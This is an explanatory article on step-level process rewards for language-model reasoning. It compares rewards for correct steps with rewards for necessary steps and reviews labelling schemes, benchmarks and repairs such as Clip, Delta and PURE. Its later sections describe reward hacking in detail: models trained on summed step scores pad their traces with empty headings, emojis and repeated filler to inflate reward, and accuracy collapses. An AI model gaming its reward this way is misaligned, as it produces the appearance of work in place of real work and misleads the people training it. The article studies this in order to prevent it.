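# Rewarding correct steps versus necessary steps in model reasoning

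## What a step reward pays for, and how a correct step can be unnecessary

A step reward is a training signal for individual steps in a language model's written reasoning, not only for its final answer. Most step rewards give a line credit for correctness, meaning that it is true and follows from the lines before it. A newer family gives credit for necessity, meaning that the model would have been less likely to reach the right answer without the line. The two kinds of reward overlap, but they differ whenever a model writes something true that the answer did not need, which reasoning models do often.

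### From a written trace to a training signal

A language model produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the question and all the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws one. Models built for hard problems write at length before giving an answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, split such an output into the query, the reasoning trace and the answer. Scoring the trace piece by piece requires dividing it into steps, usually at sentence ends or blank lines. This rule is easy to apply, but it makes the size of a step depend on how the model learned to format text in training.

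Take a shop that sells pens at 2 dollars for 3. What do 12 pens cost? Suppose a model writes this trace and then answers 8:

- S1: Pens cost 2 dollars for 3, and we want the cost of 12.
- S2: 12 / 3 = 4, so there are 4 groups.
- S3: 4 × 2 = 8.
- S4: Checking backwards, 8 / 2 = 4 groups, and 4 × 3 = 12 pens.
- S5: Other methods might also apply.

Reinforcement learning uses samples like this one to change the model. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing what to write next. The training procedure samples responses from the policy, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded responses more probable. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest version of the update. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the update multiplies the gradient of that sum by a single number,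 R − b, where R is the reward and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The calculation doesn't distinguish useful text from unnecessary text, so when the pens trace receives an above-average reward, the update raises the probability of S5 as well as S3.

R usually comes from an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and is 1 if that answer is 8 and 0 otherwise. When a program can check the answer, this reward is easy to compute and fairly reliable. But it gives very little information, because a long response gets only a single score. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites an average of about 23,000 tokens per response for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. Credit assignment is the task of working out which parts of a response were responsible for its result, and step rewards are one attempt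 at it.

A rollout is a complete response sampled from the policy, or the sampled completion of a partial one. An advantage is how much better a response, or a single action within it, did than a baseline. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training method, samples several rollouts for the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It subtracts this mean from each rollout's reward and, in the common version, divides by the group's standard deviation. In Bista's worked example, four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, which give advantages of roughly 0.9, −1.5, −0.3 and 0.9. If the pens trace were one of the two with a reward of 1, every token in it would receive the same advantage of 0.9. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit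 Where It's Due*, object to giving every token the same advantage, because useful derivations, repeated checks and abandoned branches then become more or less likely together.

A process reward scores each step of a reasoning trace. The scores usually come from a process reward model (PRM), a second model trained to produce them. PRMs first did well at picking the best of many finished solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects several such results. In one, from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a PRM choosing among 1,860 candidate solutions reached 78.2 per cent accuracy on competition mathematics problems, against 72.4 per cent for a reward model that scored only whole solutions.

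PRMs have a more mixed record as a training signal, and Liu and colleagues name reward hacking as one reason, meaning that the model gains reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. In selection, the PRM ranks solutions that already exist, whereas over many training updates the policy can find whatever text the PRM scores too highly. With step rewards, one common result is padding, in which the model adds correct but unneeded steps because each one earns reward.

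"PRM" is also an ambiguous label. Some PRMs predict whether a step is correct. Others predict the chance that the final answer will be right, given the text up to and including the step, which is how *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its score. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the correctness definition and excludes the other in a footnote. Liu and colleagues note that a logically correct step is not necessarily more likely to lead to a correct answer, so the two predictions can differ. They describe two PRMs, BiRM and DuaShepherd, that have a separate output for each. Anyone using an existing PRM should check which one it was built to predict.

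### Correct steps and necessary steps

A step is correct if its conclusion is true and follows from the preceding context, whether or not anything depends on it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines an error as a step that fails either condition. This definition is hard to apply after a first mistake. If a model writes that 12 / 3 = 5 and then that 5 × 2 = 10, the second line is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and graders could reasonably mark it correct or incorrect. Both *The Weakest Link Tells It All* and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoid this problem by looking only for the first error in a trace.

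A step is necessary if the model would be less likely to reach the right answer without it. A grader can judge whether a step is correct from the question and the text so far, but judging whether it is necessary also requires knowing something about the model, since a strong model may not need a line that a weak one depends on. People disagree about necessity even for simple material. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a statement from WorldTree V2, a collection of written explanations, that a part of something is present in that thing. One research group annotated it as necessary and another as unnecessary.

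Lee and Hockenmaier treat validity (the step has no errors) and utility (the step helps reach the right answer) as independent criteria, so a step can meet either one without the other. Small changes to the pens trace produce all four combinations.

S2 is correct and necessary. S3 multiplies the 4 from "12 / 3 = 4", and a model that had not yet found that 4 would have more ways to go wrong.

S1 is redundant, meaning correct but unnecessary, because it repeats the question. *ChainPrune* (2026) gives a similar example in its instructions for a judging model, a line recalling that x = 6 after the trace had already worked that out from 2x = 12. A step can also be redundant without repeating anything. In *ATTNPO* (2026), the instructions for annotators also list extra verification of reasoning that was already right, and a second derivation by another method after the first has succeeded.

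An incorrect step can also be necessary. Suppose S2 read "12 / 3 = 4 groups, at 3 dollars each". The price is wrong, so a careful grader would reject the line. The next line then goes back to the question and corrects the price, with "each group costs 2 dollars, so 4 × 2 = 8". The trace reaches the right answer using the 4 from the faulty line. Deleting that line lowers the chance of success as long as the count helps the model more than the wrong price hurts it.

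The fourth combination is a step that is neither correct nor necessary. If the model added after S3 that six pens would cost 5 dollars, and then ignored the remark, the trace would contain a false statement with no effect on the answer. The annotation instructions in *ATTNPO* also count such steps as redundant, which stretches the word. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, reserve "redundant" for steps that are valid but lack utility. Their convention is more useful because removing a true but unused step is a different task from removing a false one.

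Later steps can depend on a step that isn't necessary for reaching the correct answer. In the earlier trace, "12 / 3 = 5" is followed by "5 × 2 = 10". Everything after the error depends on it, but the answer is wrong, and the model would have done better without that step. A reward based only on later use would still reward the incorrect step. Zhou and colleagues build their method around the observation that an incorrect step may support all the reasoning after it. They measure both how much later steps rely on a step and whether the step moved the model towards the correct answer.

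One way to estimate how good a step is, is to sample rollouts from that point and count how many end correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how using this count as a label for correctness can mislabel steps. An incorrect step can get a high score because the policy corrects the error later, and a correct step can get a low score because the policy makes a mistake later. A high success rate after a step is therefore weak evidence that the step was correct.

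All of these combinations occur in practice. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark for finding errors in traces, where the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8 per cent on olympiad-level problems. Unnecessary steps also seem to be common. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps in frontier models' traces causally influences the final answer, and that these steps are interleaved with "decorative" ones. The causal test was approximate and applied mainly to mathematics, so the proportion could well differ in other kinds of reasoning.

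Training a model to spot errors does not teach it to spot redundancy. Xia and colleagues tested evaluators on both tasks using area under the curve (AUC), a scale on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A PRM trained on two labels, correct and incorrect, scored 77.2 at locating wrong steps and 53.0 at locating redundant ones. The team's own evaluators also learned from a third label, for steps that are correct but make no progress. The best scores among them were 92.8 for errors and 72.2 for redundancy. The third label helps, but redundancy remains much harder to detect, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of the concept.

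Three labels still cannot distinguish all four combinations of correctness and progress. In the scheme of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which Xia and colleagues adopted, a positive step is correct, reasonable and progresses towards the solution, a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and any other step is negative. The wrong price with the useful 4 therefore gets the same label as the stray remark about six pens. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) records validity and local progress in separate fields, which is enough to tell these two steps apart, but its final label is again negative for any invalid step.

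### The pens trace in numbers

The scores below are invented for illustration. The correctness score stands for a PRM's estimate of how likely the step is to be correct. The chance of success is the share of rollouts from that point that would end in the answer 8, so 0.80 after S2 means 80 rollouts in 100. Progress is the change in that chance from before a step to after it.

| Step | Content | Correctness score | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
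|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before S1) | the question alone | – | 0.60 | – |
| S1 | restates the question | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| S2 | 12 / 3 = 4 groups | 0.96 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| S3 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0.96 | 0.98 | +0.18 |
| S4 | checks backwards | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| S5 | other methods might apply | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

All five steps are scored as correct, but only S2 and S3 raise the chance of success. The restatement in S1 gets the highest correctness score, and the empty remark in S5 scores nearly as high as the division that solves half the problem.

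A PRM that scores steps by the chance of success does not fix this problem by itself. In the table, S5 scores 0.97 and S2 scores only 0.80, because S5 comes after the work is done and its score reflects the progress already made. Only the differences between rows show how much each step contributed.

These differences depend on the policy and the trace. This model starts at 0.60, so it can often answer from the question alone. A stronger model that started at 0.99 would show almost no progress at any step of the same text. Reliably distinguishing 0.98 from 0.97 would take about two thousand rollouts at each point, so the −0.01 at S5 is best treated as zero. S4's check receives no reward partly because S3 was correct, so this example doesn't show what a check is worth in a trace that contains a mistake.

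A designer of a step reward has several choices to make, and each one limits those that follow. The first is how to cut the trace into steps, and whether people or an automatic procedure decide which steps are correct. If the reward will also depend on a step's contribution, the designer can estimate it from the change in the chance of success, from what happens when the step is removed, or from whether later steps use it. The example of the false 5 showed that these estimates can disagree. The designer then has to turn the scores into a reward. Adding them up, taking the lowest, and using them to reshape the advantage that GRPO would otherwise spread evenly create different incentives, even when the scores are identical. During training, the designer has to track the number and length of the model's steps alongside its accuracy, because scores that look sensible on traces from before training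 are poor evidence about the traces a policy will write after thousands of updates against those scores.

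## Labelling steps as correct

A correctness label can come from a person, sampled continuations of the trace, a judging model or a proof checker. In their usual form, all four kinds of label count a redundant step as correct. Some labelling schemes have a separate category for steps that are true but add nothing, but this category affects the reward only if the rule that turns labels into scores uses it.

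### Human labels and the neutral category

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels for steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 competition mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem.

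The paper describes the neutral label in two slightly inconsistent ways. The labelling instructions in its appendix use neutral for a step that is correct and easy to verify but makes no progress. In the main text, neutral stands for ambiguity, such as a step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion that is still valid. PRM800K's neutral labels therefore include both redundant steps, such as a restated question, and misleading claims, so anyone who treats them as redundancy labels will pick up some misleading steps too. The quality checks do not help to separate the two. Before the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75 per cent of the time on 30 screening questions, but those questions tested whether they could spot incorrect steps, and there was no comparable test for telling neutral steps from positive ones.

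OpenAI encountered redundant steps in the first phase of labelling, which produced about 5 per cent of the data. Labellers rated several candidate next steps at a time, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Many solutions got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps", which were reasonable but made very slow progress. Requiring only that each step be acceptable was enough to produce long stretches of redundant text, even though no model was being trained on rewards at this point. For the second phase, OpenAI switched to complete solutions written in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step.

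The neutral category survived training. OpenAI's PRM learned to predict a separate probability for each of the three labels. The category disappeared when the researchers turned those probabilities into scores, because they had to count neutral as either positive or negative. They also had to choose between multiplying the step scores and taking the lowest one. They tried all four combinations, using the PRM to pick one of 1,860 candidate solutions to each test problem:

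| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The researchers called the differences minor and counted neutral steps as positive from then on. This was sensible for selecting solutions, since a solution that restates the question can still end in the right answer, and penalising the restatement would help little. But the table is no evidence that the distinction is unimportant when a policy is trained on the scores, because OpenAI did not try that.

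According to the paper, multiplying the scores does slightly penalize length. With the invented correctness scores for the pens trace, the product is 0.92 for S2 and S3 alone and 0.79 for all five steps. But multiplying also penalizes necessary steps, since adding S3 to S2 lowers the product too.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and the usual cheaper method replaces the labeller with sampling. Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues released in 2023, is the best-known PRM of this kind. A model takes the trace up to a given step and writes K completions. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* sets out the two standard ways of turning these into a label:

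- The soft label is the share of the K completions that reach the right answer.
- The hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does.

Neither rule takes the content of the step into account. Restating the question leaves the model's chance of success roughly unchanged, so the restatement gets the label the bare question would have got. In the pens example, the chance of success after S1 is 0.60. With eight completions, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9 per cent, so S1 almost certainly gets a hard label of 1. On a harder problem, which the model solves one time in twenty, all eight completions fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent, so a restated question would usually get a 0. The restatement is true but useless in both cases, and its label reflects only the difficulty of the problem.

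The same arithmetic shows how self-correction and bad luck produce wrong labels. Suppose the model has a 20 per cent chance of noticing an incorrect step and recovering. At least one of eight completions will then succeed 83 per cent of the time, and the incorrect step will get a 1. A correct step on the hard problem, with its 5 per cent chance of success, will get a 0 about two times in three. Sampling 64 completions makes the second error rarer but the first more common, because the correct step then gets a 1 in 96 per cent of cases and the incorrect step in practically all of them.

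These errors are common in real labels. The noise-aware paper compared hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K's test set, using seven models to write the completions. Agreement ranged from 61 to 67 per cent. Neither a stronger model nor more samples brought the rollout labels close to the human ones. A PRM trained on such labels learns the same mistakes. In one published example, the PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a line that treats 481 as prime, although 481 = 13 × 37. In another, it gave 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

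The paper proposes two repairs. First, a language model judges whether each successful completion reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being labelled. If so, the completion counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with human labels to between 67 and 71 per cent. Second, the researchers retrain the PRM several times, each time replacing labels that differ too much from the PRM's own scores. On ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first error, average F1 rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 with the first repair and 57.4 with both. F1 here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on error-free ones.

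The repairs target correctness and don't reduce redundancy, because a true but unnecessary line contains no error for later steps to correct. In the paper's two examples, the trace opens with a sentence announcing that the solution will follow some steps. The PRM trained on raw labels gave these openings 92.6 and 93.8, its highest score in each trace. After both repairs, they still scored 94.3 and 92.3. In the first example, every line of calculation scored lower than the announcement.

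Much of the confusion over what a PRM predicts also comes from rollout labels, which are often called correctness labels even though a PRM trained on them learns to estimate the chance of future success. If a step only restates the question, a correctness classifier should score it near 1 however hard the problem is, whereas an estimator of success should score it lower on harder problems. Scoring a few dozen such steps from problems of varying difficulty is therefore an easy way to tell which kind of PRM one has.

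### First errors, judges and proof checkers

Another approach is to find the first mistake and ignore everything after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* does this by labelling prefixes, each consisting of the question and the first t steps. The label e(t) is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 otherwise. Adding steps to a prefix doesn't remove an error, so e(t + 1) is at least e(t), and the label of the whole trace is the largest of its prefix labels.

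This scheme accepts redundant steps, because adding a true line to an error-free prefix gives another error-free prefix. It is also awkward for traces that correct their own mistakes. If S2 in the pens trace has the wrong price and the next line corrects it, the correction gets the same label as the mistake, because the mistake is still in the prefix. The paper's main method assumes that models don't correct themselves, and an appendix covers traces where they do.

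Prefix labels do not require human labellers. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a PRM to predict an error probability for each prefix, using only whether the final answer was right. Its prediction for the whole trace is an average of these probabilities that gives more weight to more suspicious prefixes but some weight to all of them. Using the highest probability instead failed in preliminary tests, because the last prefix contains the whole solution and the PRM learned to judge only that one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does not use final answers either. It places plus and minus signs after the steps and uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to those signs to find the most plausible position for the first error. Because there are only two signs, a redundant step gets a plus.

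A more common method is to ask a strong language model to act as judge. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, did this to train a PRM for subjects outside mathematics, such as law and biology. Their prompt defines three kinds of step:

- GOOD steps are correct, easy to verify, appropriate and show a reasonable direction.
- OK steps are correct but unnecessary or redundant, such as restatements and encouragement, or make only partial progress.
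- BAD steps are incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or lead to a dead end.

This scheme is close to PRM800K's, but it merges the middle category with the top one even sooner. Zeng and colleagues prompt the judge to return only the position of the first BAD step, or −1 if every step is GOOD or OK. They then label every step before the first BAD one as 1, label the BAD step as −1 and discard the rest. GOOD and OK steps therefore get the same label before training starts. Some unneeded text still counts as BAD, because the definition includes irrelevant information and circular reasoning. The remark in S5 that other methods might also apply could plausibly be judged BAD or not.

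The OK category may still have been useful. The researchers checked a sample of traces by hand and agreed with the judge on 83 per cent of those it had passed and 70 per cent of those it had flagged. They then removed the definitions and the reference answer from the prompt. Agreement on the passed traces fell from 83 to 7 per cent because the judge now found errors in nearly all of them. Since the researchers removed both parts at once, the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Plausibly, a judge passes redundant lines only if the prompt explicitly allows them. If so, the category helped by keeping redundancy from counting as an error, which is the opposite of what a designer worried about padding would want.

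*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check, the proof assistant Lean, which is a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs mechanically. The researchers asked Claude models to prove theorems in numbered English sentences, each paired with a line of Lean code, without letting the models see Lean's output. Sentences before the first failing line are labelled correct, and the sentence paired with that line and all later ones are labelled incorrect. A second model call tries once to repair syntax errors, separates mathematical failures from formal ones, and checks that the English matches the code. The resulting corpus has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps.

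Lean checks whether a line follows from what came before, so a proof can establish a true intermediate result, never use it and still compile. If the proof also passes the review, every sentence in it gets the label "correct", including the redundant ones.

The positive labels are more reliable than the negative ones. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs that the pipeline had labelled correct, and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers therefore removed proofs whose first failure was in the formalisation. Even in the two largest remaining classes of mathematical error, the reviewer considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

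Graders disagree partly about how much justification a step needs. ProcessBench allows a missing justification if the solution is still valid without it, while a gap in the formal argument can make a LeanPRM step fail. The researchers trained the same small model separately on LeanPRM and PRM800K, after converting PRM800K to two labels, which removed its neutral category. The model trained on LeanPRM did better on four of five benchmarks, but it scored 74.9 on ProcessBench, against 83.0 for the one trained on PRM800K. A strict standard like LeanPRM's favours spelling out small steps, some of which a more lenient grader would call redundant.

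### Whether trained PRMs detect redundancy

The labels give a PRM little reason to learn about redundancy, but it could still learn something about it indirectly. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PRMBENCH*. They asked GPT-4o to insert unnecessary steps into fully correct solutions from PRM800K, so that a solution that went from A to B now went from A to C to B. Volunteers reviewed a tenth of the whole benchmark and judged more than 92 per cent of the modifications sound. The redundancy category has 758 cases, with an average of two flawed steps in fifteen.

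In one case, the solution converts a million lire to dollars. GPT-4o added two lines, one repeating the division 1.50 / 1200 = 0.00125 and one repeating the final multiplication, and the benchmark counts both as errors. The original solution already contained the lines "That's the final answer" and "Right. So 1,000,000 lire is equivalent to $1250", but the stated reasons for the error labels do not mention them, so a grader that flagged them as redundant would lose marks. The test therefore measures whether a model finds the *inserted* redundancy, which probably lowers good graders' scores. Three human volunteers, each covering part of the benchmark, scored 80.2 on this category.

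Song and colleagues' second category is circular reasoning, which they treat as a special form of redundancy. Their example assumes the answer and then "verifies" it by substitution. That argument is invalid as well as unhelpful, so the plain redundancy category is the cleaner test.

The benchmark's main score averages two F1 scores, one for flagging flawed steps and one for passing the others. Open-source PRMs averaged 60.0 on the four categories of false or inconsistent statements, but 50.5 on redundancy, where random guessing gives about 50. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best of them overall at 68.2, scored 50.4 on redundancy because it passed nearly every step. The detailed results below are easier to interpret than the averages. The first two columns come from the redundancy cases, and the third from separate cases with false statements inserted.

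| Model | Redundant steps flagged | Other steps flagged by mistake | False statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 43.7% | 44.4% | 68.0% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 1.2% | 3.9% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.5% | 2.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 2.6% | 50.6% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 6.0% | 23.7% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 25.3% | 14.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 70.4% | 33.5% | 55.4% |
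| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, prompted as a judge | 47.1% | 9.1% | 55.5% |

Math-Shepherd flagged almost half of the redundant steps, but it flagged ordinary steps just as often, so its score carries no information about redundancy. The larger Qwen model flagged half of the false statements but about one redundant step in twenty. The RLHFlow model flagged redundant steps less often than ordinary ones. A correctness classifier works as trained when it passes a correct repetition, so its scores should not be expected to discourage repetition.

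Xia and colleagues trained their ReasonEval evaluators on all three PRM800K labels. Keeping the neutral label lets the evaluators score a step's redundancy separately from its validity. They predict a probability for each label. Validity is the sum of the positive and neutral probabilities, and redundancy is the neutral probability alone. If a step that restates the question got 0.20 for positive, 0.75 for neutral and 0.05 for negative, its validity would be 0.95 and its redundancy 0.75, so it would be rated as correct but probably unnecessary.

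ReasonEval-7B had the best redundancy score among the open-source PRMs, at 61.0, and flagged a redundant step about four times as often as an ordinary one. On the benchmark's biology, chemistry and physics versions, it scored between 69.4 and 74.5 on redundancy, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored below 45 despite having the best overall result among the PRMs. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models differ in more than their labels. ReasonEval-7B also missed three quarters of the redundant steps in the mathematics cases. The 34B version missed the same share and raised more than twice as many false alarms.

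Song and colleagues suggest another remedy for future work, which they did not test: reducing the proportion of neutral steps in a PRM's training data. This might make a PRM less likely to approve such steps, but it would also remove the examples from which the PRM could learn to recognise them. ReasonEval's results suggest that giving neutral steps a separate label is a better starting point.

PRMs are usually chosen by how well they pick the best of several solutions, and that test would not reveal any of this. Song and colleagues also used 13 PRMs to pick the best of eight solutions on four datasets. The PRMs' average accuracies all fell between 82.6 and 84.4 per cent, while their overall scores on the step-level benchmark ranged from 47.0 to 68.2. Math-Shepherd had the lowest step-level score of the 13 but was among the better selectors.

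Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested 2026 models on the same benchmark but used a different measure. They asked the models to label steps as correct or incorrect and counted how often they located the first flawed step. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 both reached 48.6 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 47.1. These figures are surprisingly low, given that the same models scored between 79.8 and 84.9 on ProcessBench. Redundant and circular cases make up about a quarter of the step-level benchmark, and a model that correctly finds no mathematical error in a redundant case is marked wrong. That probably explains part of the gap, but the published results do not separate the categories, so they do not show how well these models recognise a redundant step when asked to look for one.

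## Adding up rewards for correct steps, and the padding that follows

The simplest way to turn step scores into a reward is to add them up. PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so an extra step can only raise the total. In the pens example, the correctness scores of all five steps add up to 4.77. S2 and S3, the steps that solve the problem, contribute 1.92 of that. The other 2.85 comes from restating the question, checking a correct answer and mentioning other methods.

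Reinforcement learning usually evaluates a step by its return, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the trace. The return at S1 is 2.90 if the trace stops after S3 and 4.77 if it continues to S5, so training favours the extra steps and whatever earlier in the trace tends to lead to them. Adding an outcome reward doesn't correct this, because the short and long traces both end in 8 and receive the same outcome reward.

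### Training a model on the sum

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early, detailed test of this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return and uses that prediction as the baseline. Their PRM learned from hard rollout labels, based on eight completions per step by a larger model. During training, a right answer earned 5 points and each step earned its PRM score, so six steps scoring close to 1 earned more than a right answer.

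The table shows percentage accuracy on the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model always takes its most probable next token for the greedy figures, and draws tokens at random according to their probabilities for the sampled figures. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
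| Outcome reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward + learned predictor of the outcome | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Outcome reward + PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome reward + normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Outcome reward + normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Outcome reward + Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome reward + Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
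| Outcome reward + Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

With the outcome reward alone, greedy accuracy rose from 24.90 to 30.58. Adding the PRM scores cut it to 11.16 after a single epoch, less than half the accuracy before training. Responses also became much longer and had many more steps. Normalising the scores only delayed the damage. Accuracy fell by no more than about one point in the first two epochs, so a designer who stopped there would have missed the larger drop that followed.

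In one sample, the question asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model's first steps were headings such as "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98), "Establish formula" (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93). Towards the end, it wrote an emoji (0.20), "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13) as separate steps. The return for the whole trace was 146.42. Each step can earn at most 1 and the right answer earns 5, so the trace must have had at least 142 steps.

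Gao and colleagues describe this as repeating correct but unnecessary steps. That fits the headings but not the emoji, which the PRM scored as probably wrong. The emoji still raised the total reward, because its score of 0.20 was above zero. The model could gain reward by padding because the PRM scored empty headings like real work and because no step could lower the total. A better PRM would fix only the first problem, since even filler that scores 0.01 adds up if the model writes enough of it.

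Researchers have since met the same problem outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was trained to write critiques of answers and earned a process reward when they resembled human critiques. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, its responses became excessively long, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools over many turns. Its process reward encouraged visual inspection, reasoning and reflection. When that reward had a fixed weight, the agent spent too many of its limited turns on these behaviours, and 44.1 per cent of its rollouts were truncated, compared with 0.3 per cent under the outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened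 the problem and kept some of the benefit of early guidance.

### Why shorter is not simply better

Length seems to be the problem, so penalising it is a natural response. Gao and colleagues tested two such penalties without training anything. They took correct solutions, such as one about dividing 220 baseball cards among brothers, and padded them in three ways:

- adding meaningless steps at the end, such as "Step done"
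- repeating a step from the middle
- repeating the final sentence that gives the answer

They then compared each padded solution's return with the original's. Under the plain sum, adding meaningless steps or repeating middle steps raised the return considerably.

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each step's score, and it still favoured both kinds of padding. The pens example shows why. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, S2 and S3 earn 0.92 and the full trace earns 2.27, since every step still scores above the penalty. To make the restatement in S1 unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed 0.98, and then S2 and S3 would lose reward as well. No fixed penalty can separate the two kinds of step when the redundant one has the higher score. (The formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the penalty by the step's position, although the text calls it constant. On that version padding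 eventually stops paying, but late necessary steps become expensive too.)

Length normalisation divides the total by the number of steps to give an average. An extra step then raises the reward if it scores above the average so far. S2 and S3 average 0.960. Adding S1 and S4 raises the average to 0.968, and adding the vaguer S5 then lowers it to 0.954. The safest way to raise an average is to add very easy statements, and in Gao and colleagues' test, a solution that repeated its final sentence often enough scored higher than the original. The length penalty failed this test as well.

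### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes that cap the total reward. One of them, Clip, gives each step a reward of min(score − threshold, 0), so a step that scores above the threshold gets 0 and a step below it loses the difference. With a threshold of 0.95, the first four steps of the pens trace get 0 and S5 gets 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, for a total of −0.05. A trace with only S2 and S3 would total 0. Extra steps can no longer raise the total, and filler that scores below the threshold lowers it each time the model repeats it.

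Choosing the threshold requires care. At 0.97, S2 and S3 would each lose 0.01, while the restatement and the check would still lose nothing.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's own. Let r(k) be the PRM score of step k in a trace of K steps. The rewards are:

- r(k) − r(k + 1) for every step before the second-last
- r(K − 1) for the second-last step
- 0 for the last step, since the outcome reward already covers it

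When these are added up, each subtracted score cancels against the same score in the next term:

[r(1) − r(2)] + [r(2) − r(3)] + … + [r(K − 2) − r(K − 1)] + r(K − 1) = r(1)

The rewards for the pens trace are 0.02, 0.00, −0.01, 0.97 and 0, which add up to 0.98, the score of S1. The scores cancel in the same way when the sum starts at a later step, so the return at step k is r(k) plus the outcome reward. Each step before the last is judged by its own score, and nothing the model writes afterwards can add to that score.

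A progress reward subtracts the score *before* a step and needs scores that estimate the chance of success, so Delta only resembles one. With correctness scores, Delta still slightly rewards the restatement. S2 and S3 alone would earn 0.96, and opening with S1 adds 0.02.

Both repairs prevented the collapse. Greedy accuracy was 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both, against 30.58% for the outcome reward alone. Using both repairs thus added 0.86 percentage points, or about 43 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. The outcome reward alone had added 5.68 points over the untrained model. Chance variation in a test of this size is about 0.65 points for each figure, so the greedy result on this model is weak evidence of any benefit.

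The results on other models are similar. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding both repairs to the outcome reward changed greedy accuracy on MATH by −0.42 to +0.86 points, with an average of +0.36. The gains in sampled accuracy are more convincing because they appeared on all six models, ranging from 0.4 to 1.8 points. A PRM that had ruined training now helped a little, but it required labelling steps and running a second model.

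### Taking the lowest score instead of the sum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Summation* that researchers often rate a solution by its lowest step score when they use PRMs to choose among finished solutions, but add the scores up in training. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the solution's lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0. In the pens trace, S5 has the lowest score, so the return is 0.90 at every step. Without S5, the lowest score would be 0.96, whether or not the trace included S1 and S4.

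To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE keeps the sum but first reweights the scores:

r*(i) = r(i) × exp(−r(i)/T) / Σ exp(−r(j)/T)

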